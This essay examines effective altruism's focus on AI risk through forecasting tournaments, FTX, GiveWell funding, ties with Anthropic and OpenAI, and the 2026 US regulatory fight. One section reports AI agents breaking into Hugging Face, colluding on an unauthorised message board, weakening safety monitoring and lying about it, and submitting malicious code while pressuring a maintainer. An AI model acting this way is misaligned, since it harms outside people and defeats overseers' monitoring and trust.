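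The reasons members give have shifted further since then. In 2015 they talked about 10⁵² future lives, and in 2026 they are more likely to talk about people alive now. People should change their reasons as they learn more, so the shift alone doesn't prove bias. But someone who drops one of two reasons for a belief should normally become less confident, and if members' confidence never changes, that supports the critics' charge of bias.

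In a later forum note, Garfinkel explained how even careful people could end up most worried about the threats they understand least. Suppose ten possible threats each have a 10 per cent chance of being real. If researchers can study five of them properly, they will probably rule out at least four. The other five, which nobody knows how to study, stay at 10 per cent and so rank above the ones ruled out. He thinks the risks from AI are harder to study than those from climate change, for which researchers can use tested models and a long record of past temperatures.

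Garfinkel doesn't call this irrational. A danger that nobody can rule out deserves more attention than one already ruled out, even if that attention will probably look misguided later. The ranking still partly reflects ignorance, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery about AI.

The blogger Venkatesh Rao has known the rationalist community for nearly 20 years and has many friends in it, but he doesn't share its basic ideas. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, says that effective altruists and their allies are good at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. They will argue over whether a probability is 60 or 80 per cent without asking whether the concepts behind it make sense. Sempere makes the same distinction in a form that allows a calculation. If a model puts the risk at 80 per cent, but there is only an even chance that the model is any good, and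 the risk would otherwise be 5 per cent, then

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

He has the impression that the most worried people skip this step. Rao would probably say that the calculation misses his point, because it turns doubt about the model into one more number.

### Other risks as a check

If the movement exaggerates risks in general, its estimates should also be too high for dangers that other experts study. Thorstad has tested this in a blog series, *Exaggerating the Risks*, which began with Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change. Parts 9 to 11 give reasons to doubt high estimates for engineered pandemics, which Ord thinks have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad took it to be uncontroversial that most experts are deeply sceptical of that number, and one of the most popular comments on the forum criticised him for saying so.

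The 2022 tournament allows a rough comparison. Its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future, gave these chances of human extinction by 2100:

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 times |
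| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 times |

An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, so Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters'. But that also applies to nuclear war, where they nearly agree, so he doesn't inflate every risk. They disagree about the two dangers with the least history to go on, where Garfinkel's argument implies that judgement has the most influence. The disagreement doesn't show whose judgement is better.

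### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on particular dangers and 80 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid participants partly for predicting what others would say and partly for arguments that changed minds.

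According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and the AI experts put the chance of extinction from that cause at 3 per cent. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may come from temperament.

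The organisers hoped that the groups would learn from each other and settle on shared numbers. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Critics of effective altruism often cite the superforecasters in a tournament that partly compared the movement with outsiders. About 42 per cent of the experts in the tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those who took the risk of the world ending most seriously.

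The superforecasters had weaknesses too. Some participants complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. When the organisers asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these risks, each gave AI the largest share. So someone can think the movement's risk estimates are far too high and still agree with it about where extra money should go.

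By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. This table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average chance each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
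| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected green technology to improve much faster than it did. Most individuals did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change.

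The worried participants could reasonably take some credit for the results in the table. But the institute also found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters had also said how much such news should change their estimates. When asked to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. The new estimate was more than four times as high, but still a third of the AI experts' estimate and a tenth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe.

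### Why the two sides stay apart

The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4.

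The two sides understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments, and some of their forecasts were close. Both thought there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a terrible outcome from AI, and the worried experts gave 40 per cent. They disagreed mainly about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

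That reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Neither view is unreasonable, and a person could hold either without pressure from friends.

The study did find one sign of such pressure on both sides. Of the things people said would change their minds by 2030, one of the most informative was whether their peers had changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may be slow to respond to evidence that each member has seen.

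Some sceptics said that a 1 per cent risk was already far too high, and one thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent risk in the same way. Governments may be right to do so, but a donor choosing between AI and malaria would be wrong to. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion of AI safety work has to remove about 1/8,000 of a 20 per cent risk to match bednets. If the risk is 0.12 per cent, it has to remove about 1/48, which few people would be confident it could do.

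The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry. In spring 2026, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that over nine months superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. Both groups still expected AGI only around mid-century, two decades later than the forecasters closest to the movement. They were also still underestimating AI. They predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours with 80 per cent reliability, but METR had already measured one at just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

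A month later the panel considered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. Superforecasters put the chance of a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 70 per cent by 2050, above the experts' 62 per cent. So the belief that AI will do serious harm is no longer peculiar to effective altruists and their friends, though the belief that it has a large chance of killing everyone is still mostly confined to them.

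### Predictions that failed and warnings that came true

Several of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were bad. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel recalls that in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Two years later he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he still expected one small project to make a sudden leap without much computing power, but the AI of 2026 came from huge companies that spent enormous sums on chips. Garfinkel was looking for failures, so his list doesn't show how often Yudkowsky was right.

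Yudkowsky did better later. By early 2022, he had given AI at least a 16 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8 per cent, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent.

The movement's warnings about how AI systems would behave have held up better than the dates it predicted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described how a system might find ways to score well that its designers never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn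 how the test was scored.

In October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. During a test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how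 much they had really improved.

People who dismissed talk of deceptive AI as science fiction were wrong. But the incidents don't look much like the story Garfinkel criticised in 2018, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues one simple goal until nothing is left. Hundreds of similar agents cooperated to find out how a test worked, and people discovered what they had done. The institute reported that its incident caused no harm.

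Being right about AI progress, or even about AI misbehaviour, does not prove that someone is right about extinction. Extinction requires several things to happen, and these events are evidence about only some of them. Take a sceptic who in 2022 gave a 50 per cent chance of extremely capable AI this century, a 40 per cent chance that it would then try to take control, a 20 per cent chance that nobody could stop it and a 25 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone:

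0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1%

If the events of 2025 and 2026 made her certain that such AI was coming and doubled her estimate that it would try to take control, her answer would rise to 4 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, she would also have to change her mind about whether people could stop it and what it would do next, and there is little evidence so far about either.

She should still ask why she was wrong in 2022. If she underestimated AI because she assumed that the world changes slowly, the same assumption may also explain her confidence that people would have time to stop it.

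### FTX and the prize for changing minds

Unusually for a foundation, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, mostly to reduce existential risks. In September 2022 it published its main beliefs about AI, including a 15 per cent chance that AGI, if people built it by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. It offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that moved its estimates far enough in either direction.

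FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, and the fund's staff resigned before they could judge the entries. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six essays. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or AGI further away than people in the movement tended to think. One pointed out that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform or end the world within 30 years.

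The prizes show that the funders wanted to hear objections, at least of a certain kind. But it is much easier to award a prize for a good counterargument than to cut a budget because of one. The judges also held the beliefs being challenged, and an essay had to engage with their probabilities to win. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the definition of catastrophe contains a disputed idea of a good future would therefore have been hard to enter.

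Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was extreme. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the first. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided that the second Earth was worth as much as the first, and that he would keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, so he was right by expected value alone, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no Earths are left.

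He had a more ordinary argument for taking risks with money. A second million dollars does much less for a rich person than the first did, but it buys a charity nearly as many bednets, so someone who plans to give everything away can reasonably take bigger gambles. This argument is sound for a small donor but much weaker for someone who provides a large share of a cause's money, because the organisations that depend on him can't replace it if he loses. It never justified gambling with FTX customers' deposits, about $8 billion of which was missing.

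Critics see Bankman-Fried's fraud as a logical result of the movement's ideas. He did take expected value more literally than almost anyone, and people who teach that way of thinking should expect an occasional student like him. But one man's crimes are poor evidence of how thousands of others handle risk. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points of their own case, and the movement's career advice had warned against doing serious harm for the sake of a greater good.

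The FTX case is better evidence of how the movement's leaders judged a friend who was also a major donor than of how a shared focus on the singularity affects judgement. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the leaders about Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018. The leaders had far more evidence about him than anyone has about superintelligence, and they still misjudged him. Professional investors, most of whom had never heard those warnings, also misjudged him and put about $1.8 billion into FTX.

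## What other causes and the AI industry gained or lost

Biased judgement matters most if it leads to worse results. Critics say that the focus on AI has taken money and people from causes such as malaria, drawn attention away from the damage AI already does, and helped build the industry that effective altruists fear. Whether each criticism is right depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

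### Lives saved through GiveWell

On a page updated in October 2026, GiveWell (2019) estimates that the money it directed from 2009 to 2025 will prevent more than 430,000 deaths, up from an earlier estimate of 340,000. It expects its 2025 grants to save about 86,000 lives, which would account for nearly all of the increase.

Nobody counted these lives one by one. GiveWell starts with trials that measured how far nets or medicines reduce child deaths and applies the result to the death rate where a charity works. It then adjusts for problems such as nets that nobody sleeps under, and for what other donors would have paid for anyway. This gives a cost per life, and dividing the money by that cost gives the number of lives. In 2021 a net cost about $5 to deliver and GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with nets at $5,500, so saving one life took

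$5,500 ÷ $5 = 1,100 nets

No one can say which of the 1,100 nets saved a life. An error of 10 per cent in the cost per life would change the total by about 40,000 deaths.

GiveWell (2025) expected its 2024 grants to save 74,000 lives, but that total counts only the 17 grants meant to reduce deaths and leaves out the good done by the other 38. In "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (Wired, 2024), the philosopher Leif Wenar objected that GiveWell advertised the lives it saved and gave far less prominence to the harm aid can do, for example when people fish with treated bed nets and deplete the stocks they live on. If he is right, the health charities do less good than GiveWell thinks, so the movement loses less by spending on AI instead.

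Effective altruists also built on other people's work. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) points out that the economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were using randomised trials to test anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed. They won a Nobel prize for this work in 2019. GiveWell added a ranking by cost-effectiveness and has directed more than $3.5 billion to the programmes it recommends.

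### Whether global health lost money

Funding for global health grew while spending on AI rose. GiveWell directed 8 per cent more money in 2025 than in 2024 and raised 49 per cent more. Funding for its four top charities fell by 59 per cent, which GiveWell attributes to how much those charities needed that year. The total for the top four excludes another $63 million that GiveWell gave for bednets through a different programme.

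Governments did far more damage to global health in 2025 than any change in the movement's priorities did. The United States was spending over $10 billion a year on health in poor countries before it froze and cut foreign aid. GiveWell made 25 grants, worth $53 million in total, to meet urgent needs that the cuts created.

GiveWell's records do contain one worrying sign, which is that it has fewer small donors than it used to:

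| Donations through GiveWell | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors giving under $1,000 | 30,957 | 20,799 | 23,253 |
| Donors giving $1 million or more | 18 | 26 | 39 |
| Total given | $216 million | $256 million | $496 million |

People giving $1 million or more supplied 87 per cent of the growth between 2024 and 2025. The number of ordinary donors fell most steeply in 2022, when stock markets dropped and FTX collapsed, and rose again in 2025, when AI was more prominent than ever. This timing makes it less likely that donors left because the movement became known for AI.

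Health funding grew, but it could have grown faster. Donors in the movement gave about $600 million to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025. At between $5,500 and $8,000 per life, the same money would have saved 75,000 to 109,000 people through malaria charities, about as many as GiveWell expects to save with all its grants for that year. That is a fair measure of what was lost by spending the money on AI and pandemics instead. Whether that spending was justified depends on the break-even calculation for AI safety, not on whether the health budget grew.

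The figure also assumes that charities could have used the extra money immediately. GiveWell says global needs still far exceed its resources, but its researchers have to find and check good programmes before it can fund them.

### People are harder to share than money

The effective altruism movement could double its spending on health and still lose some of the people who make that spending effective. A foundation can split $1 billion between malaria and AI and change the split next year, but a person usually has one job at a time, and an epidemiologist who spends five years on AI policy may find it hard to go back to epidemiology.

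GiveWell had 74 full-time researchers in August 2026. It directed $427 million in 2025, or nearly $6 million per researcher, so a researcher who makes that share of the money do 1 per cent more good is worth about $58,000 a year to the programmes. An economist who chooses AI over GiveWell is a loss to global health, but a machine-learning engineer probably isn't, because the engineer's main alternative was a job at a technology company.

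*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post by a worried member, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of promoting itself as a way to fight global poverty and then focusing on AI. The accusation is stronger about careers than about donations, because donations to GiveWell's funds pay for health programmes, while a student who joins out of concern about poverty may get advice mostly about AI.

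Nobody has counted how many people would have worked on health if the movement had cared less about AI. GiveWell, at least, doesn't seem short of staff. In 2025 it spent 17 per cent more on staff and contractors than the year before, made 128 grants, up from 55, and supported nearly twice as many organisations. Smaller health charities may have had more trouble finding staff, but they publish less about it.

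If new people followed MacAskill and chose the newer questions about AGI over technical safety research, AI safety would become less crowded, but this would not help efforts against malaria.

### Extinction and the harm AI does now

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored harm already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few firms. They argued that worrying about extinction takes limited attention away from problems like biased hiring software and police surveillance. They also argued that talk of godlike machines helps the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and puts the blame for harm on the machine instead of the firm that built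 it.

The journal Nature took a similar position that summer in an editorial urging people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper written partly in response, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't show how much attention is left for everything else.

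Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

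The items about extinction did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss should have fallen. This is how those ratings changed, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
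|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes were in the opposite direction to what the distraction claim predicts. The exception, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three of those would look true by chance if all were false. When they repeated the question with more people, the fall disappeared. The only change in the table that clearly survived the correction was the rise of 0.18, so reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about present harms too.

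*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes has called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been trying to help the people who fear it. A plausible explanation of her result, suggested by the post's title, is that learning AI might be dangerous in one way makes people more willing to believe it is dangerous in others.

But the experiments have limits. By 2024 most people, including those in the control group, had already heard warnings about AI and extinction, so showing participants five more items couldn't measure the effect of a year of such coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately and could raise every rating at once, whereas legislators have limited time. If a parliament can pass only one AI law this year, ministers who worry equally about surveillance and superintelligence still have to decide which the law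 will cover.

Critics have some evidence that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The British summit of 2023, for example, left most present harms to a fringe event. But one law can address both, as the European Union's AI Act did the following year. It restricts facial recognition and risky uses of AI in hiring, and it puts duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Nobody knows whether the Act would have protected workers better if lawmakers had never heard of existential risk.

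On funding, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, along with grants from OpenAI and a British government project. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against harmful uses of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. Open Philanthropy's spending probably took very little money from research on bias, since its main alternatives were pandemics, farm animals and global health. But a government with a fixed budget for AI research may well have less money for one if it funds the other.

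The two kinds of harm are also becoming harder to separate. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and people who worry about losing control of AI saw an early example of what they fear. Better monitoring of agents would help with both kinds of harm, but it would do little for someone who loses a job to AI or is denied a loan by a biased program.

### The grant to OpenAI

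In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Open Philanthropy promised more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it received in total donations as a charity. But the grant was small compared with Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in 2019 and far more later. OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant.

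The influence didn't last either. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and Helen Toner joined it. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman because they no longer trusted him to be candid with them. Although people who cared about safety had won the board vote, staff and investors forced Altman's return within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

Ideas may have sped up AI more than the grant did. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran.

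Safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and others published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, intended for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used that approach to make ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. This is probably the best example of people who worried about powerful AI helping to bring it about. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the same year for reasons unrelated to safety. Powerful AI was coming anyway, and the movement may have brought it forward by months or years.

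### Ties with Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Three of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. That spring, a trust with power over who became an Anthropic director had three members: Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism; a former managing director of GiveWell; and the head of a health charity that GiveWell funds.

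Torres overstates Anthropic's ties to effective altruism in calling it "basically an EA organization". The company has 5,300 staff, many of whom have no link to the movement, and its leaders now keep their distance from it. But Daniela Amodei understated the connection when she told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term outdated.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists can't stop the AI industry because they have too many links with it and are too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

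The money at stake is a good reason to worry about effective altruism's closeness to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the offering price. If a law that slowed AI development halved the share price, the causes they might support would lose $56 billion, 28 times what the whole movement gave in 2025. Malaria charities would lose too, so even an effective altruist with no interest in AI now has a reason to hope that Anthropic does well. Even without corruption, a charity might criticise Anthropic a little less often than it criticises OpenAI, and outsiders would be right to allow for that when they read its advice.

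Some people have spoken out despite the conflict of interest. The day before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded early on, published a statement about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. In the comments under *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a post that gives up on persuading people who work for AI companies, one reader cites a poll in which only 5 per cent of EA Forum users wanted to speed AI up. Another reader had given $30,000 to a group that campaigns for a pause.

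### Utilitarians and the human future

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that many influential staff at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whatever produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people while using less energy, this view would favour giving them nearly everything. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control, but utilitarians at a company releasing a powerful AI anyway because they think it would govern better.

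Hendrycks quotes a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. He compares the human share to a terrarium, but if the resources are those of our galaxy, 0.01 per cent is more than 10 million stars. He argues more convincingly that events may not allow a compromise, and that someone who would accept this split has shown which side they would choose if they had to.

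The argument from future lives does lead toward replacing humanity with digital minds. Most of Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives are minds running on computers, so anyone who relies on that figure already counts such minds as lives. The argument from present lives gives no reason to replace humanity, because the people alive now would lose everything.

Hendrycks has little evidence that anyone at a company would act this way, and he grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. That figure is one person's guess about the whole profession, most of which has no connection to effective altruism. Even a strict utilitarian should fear an AI with the wrong goals, because it might fill the galaxy with machines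 that feel nothing. Hendrycks argues more convincingly that a few people with unusual values shouldn't decide the matter for everyone else.

### Careful people at the frontier

The usual defence of working at Anthropic is that somebody will build powerful AI, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. Karnofsky argues that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for rivals to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and learn what advanced AI can do.

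In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move to the company. He had studied AI risk for the funder for nearly seven years, and left to help decide what character and values Anthropic's Claude models should have. He thinks this may be the most useful thing he can do, but he also supports holding back the development of more capable AI. He accepted shares in the company and admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe should stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

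Whether the defence works depends on how much an extra company speeds up the race. Suppose that the first company to build superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful newcomer would have only a 10 per cent chance, and it has a 30 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk falls to

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But if the extra competition makes every company hurry, and that raises each one's risk by a quarter, the total becomes

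0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 25% = 21.25%

The world would then be safer without the careful company. With these numbers, the benefit disappears once the race raises everyone's risk by about 18 per cent.

Anthropic's record supports both sides. Earlier this year it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Scharpf acknowledges, while OpenAI rushed to sign. It also let METR's staff inspect its work for months. But the speed-up they found there is now the best evidence that the rapid AI progress Anthropic's founders feared is happening.

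Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be better than the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. An engineer choosing between Anthropic and a less careful rival may only need to compare the companies. A donor or a government can also support a slower pace for all AI companies, and the fact that Anthropic is better than OpenAI is no argument against that.

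## The charge in the American fight over AI regulation

Slowing down every AI company would take a law or a treaty. In September 2026 the Trump administration began to use effective altruism's reputation as an argument against both. It portrayed the movement as a rich network with an agenda. Critics had first described the movement that way three years earlier, but they mostly wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

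### The network in Washington

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The article was part of a Politico series on effective altruism's influence, which is listed in *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*.

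Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023 alone, more than $15 million to RAND, a large policy research organisation.

The critics Bordelon quoted feared that all this would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, added that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing, which doesn't fit the idea that the network was working for the company.

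Other outlets soon picked up the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, identified several well-funded groups, most with links to the movement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later brought the story to conservative readers and stressed RAND's influence on the Biden administration. That made it easier to present the network as an arm of the Democratic Party.

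### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). People were already nervous because both companies had admitted over the summer that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems.

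Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, whereas Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 covered a whole century. Within days Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

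Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump listed the fear of AI alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, which he also calls hoaxes. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

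A Pentagon account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with links to effective altruism and former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the recent alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the administration's posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

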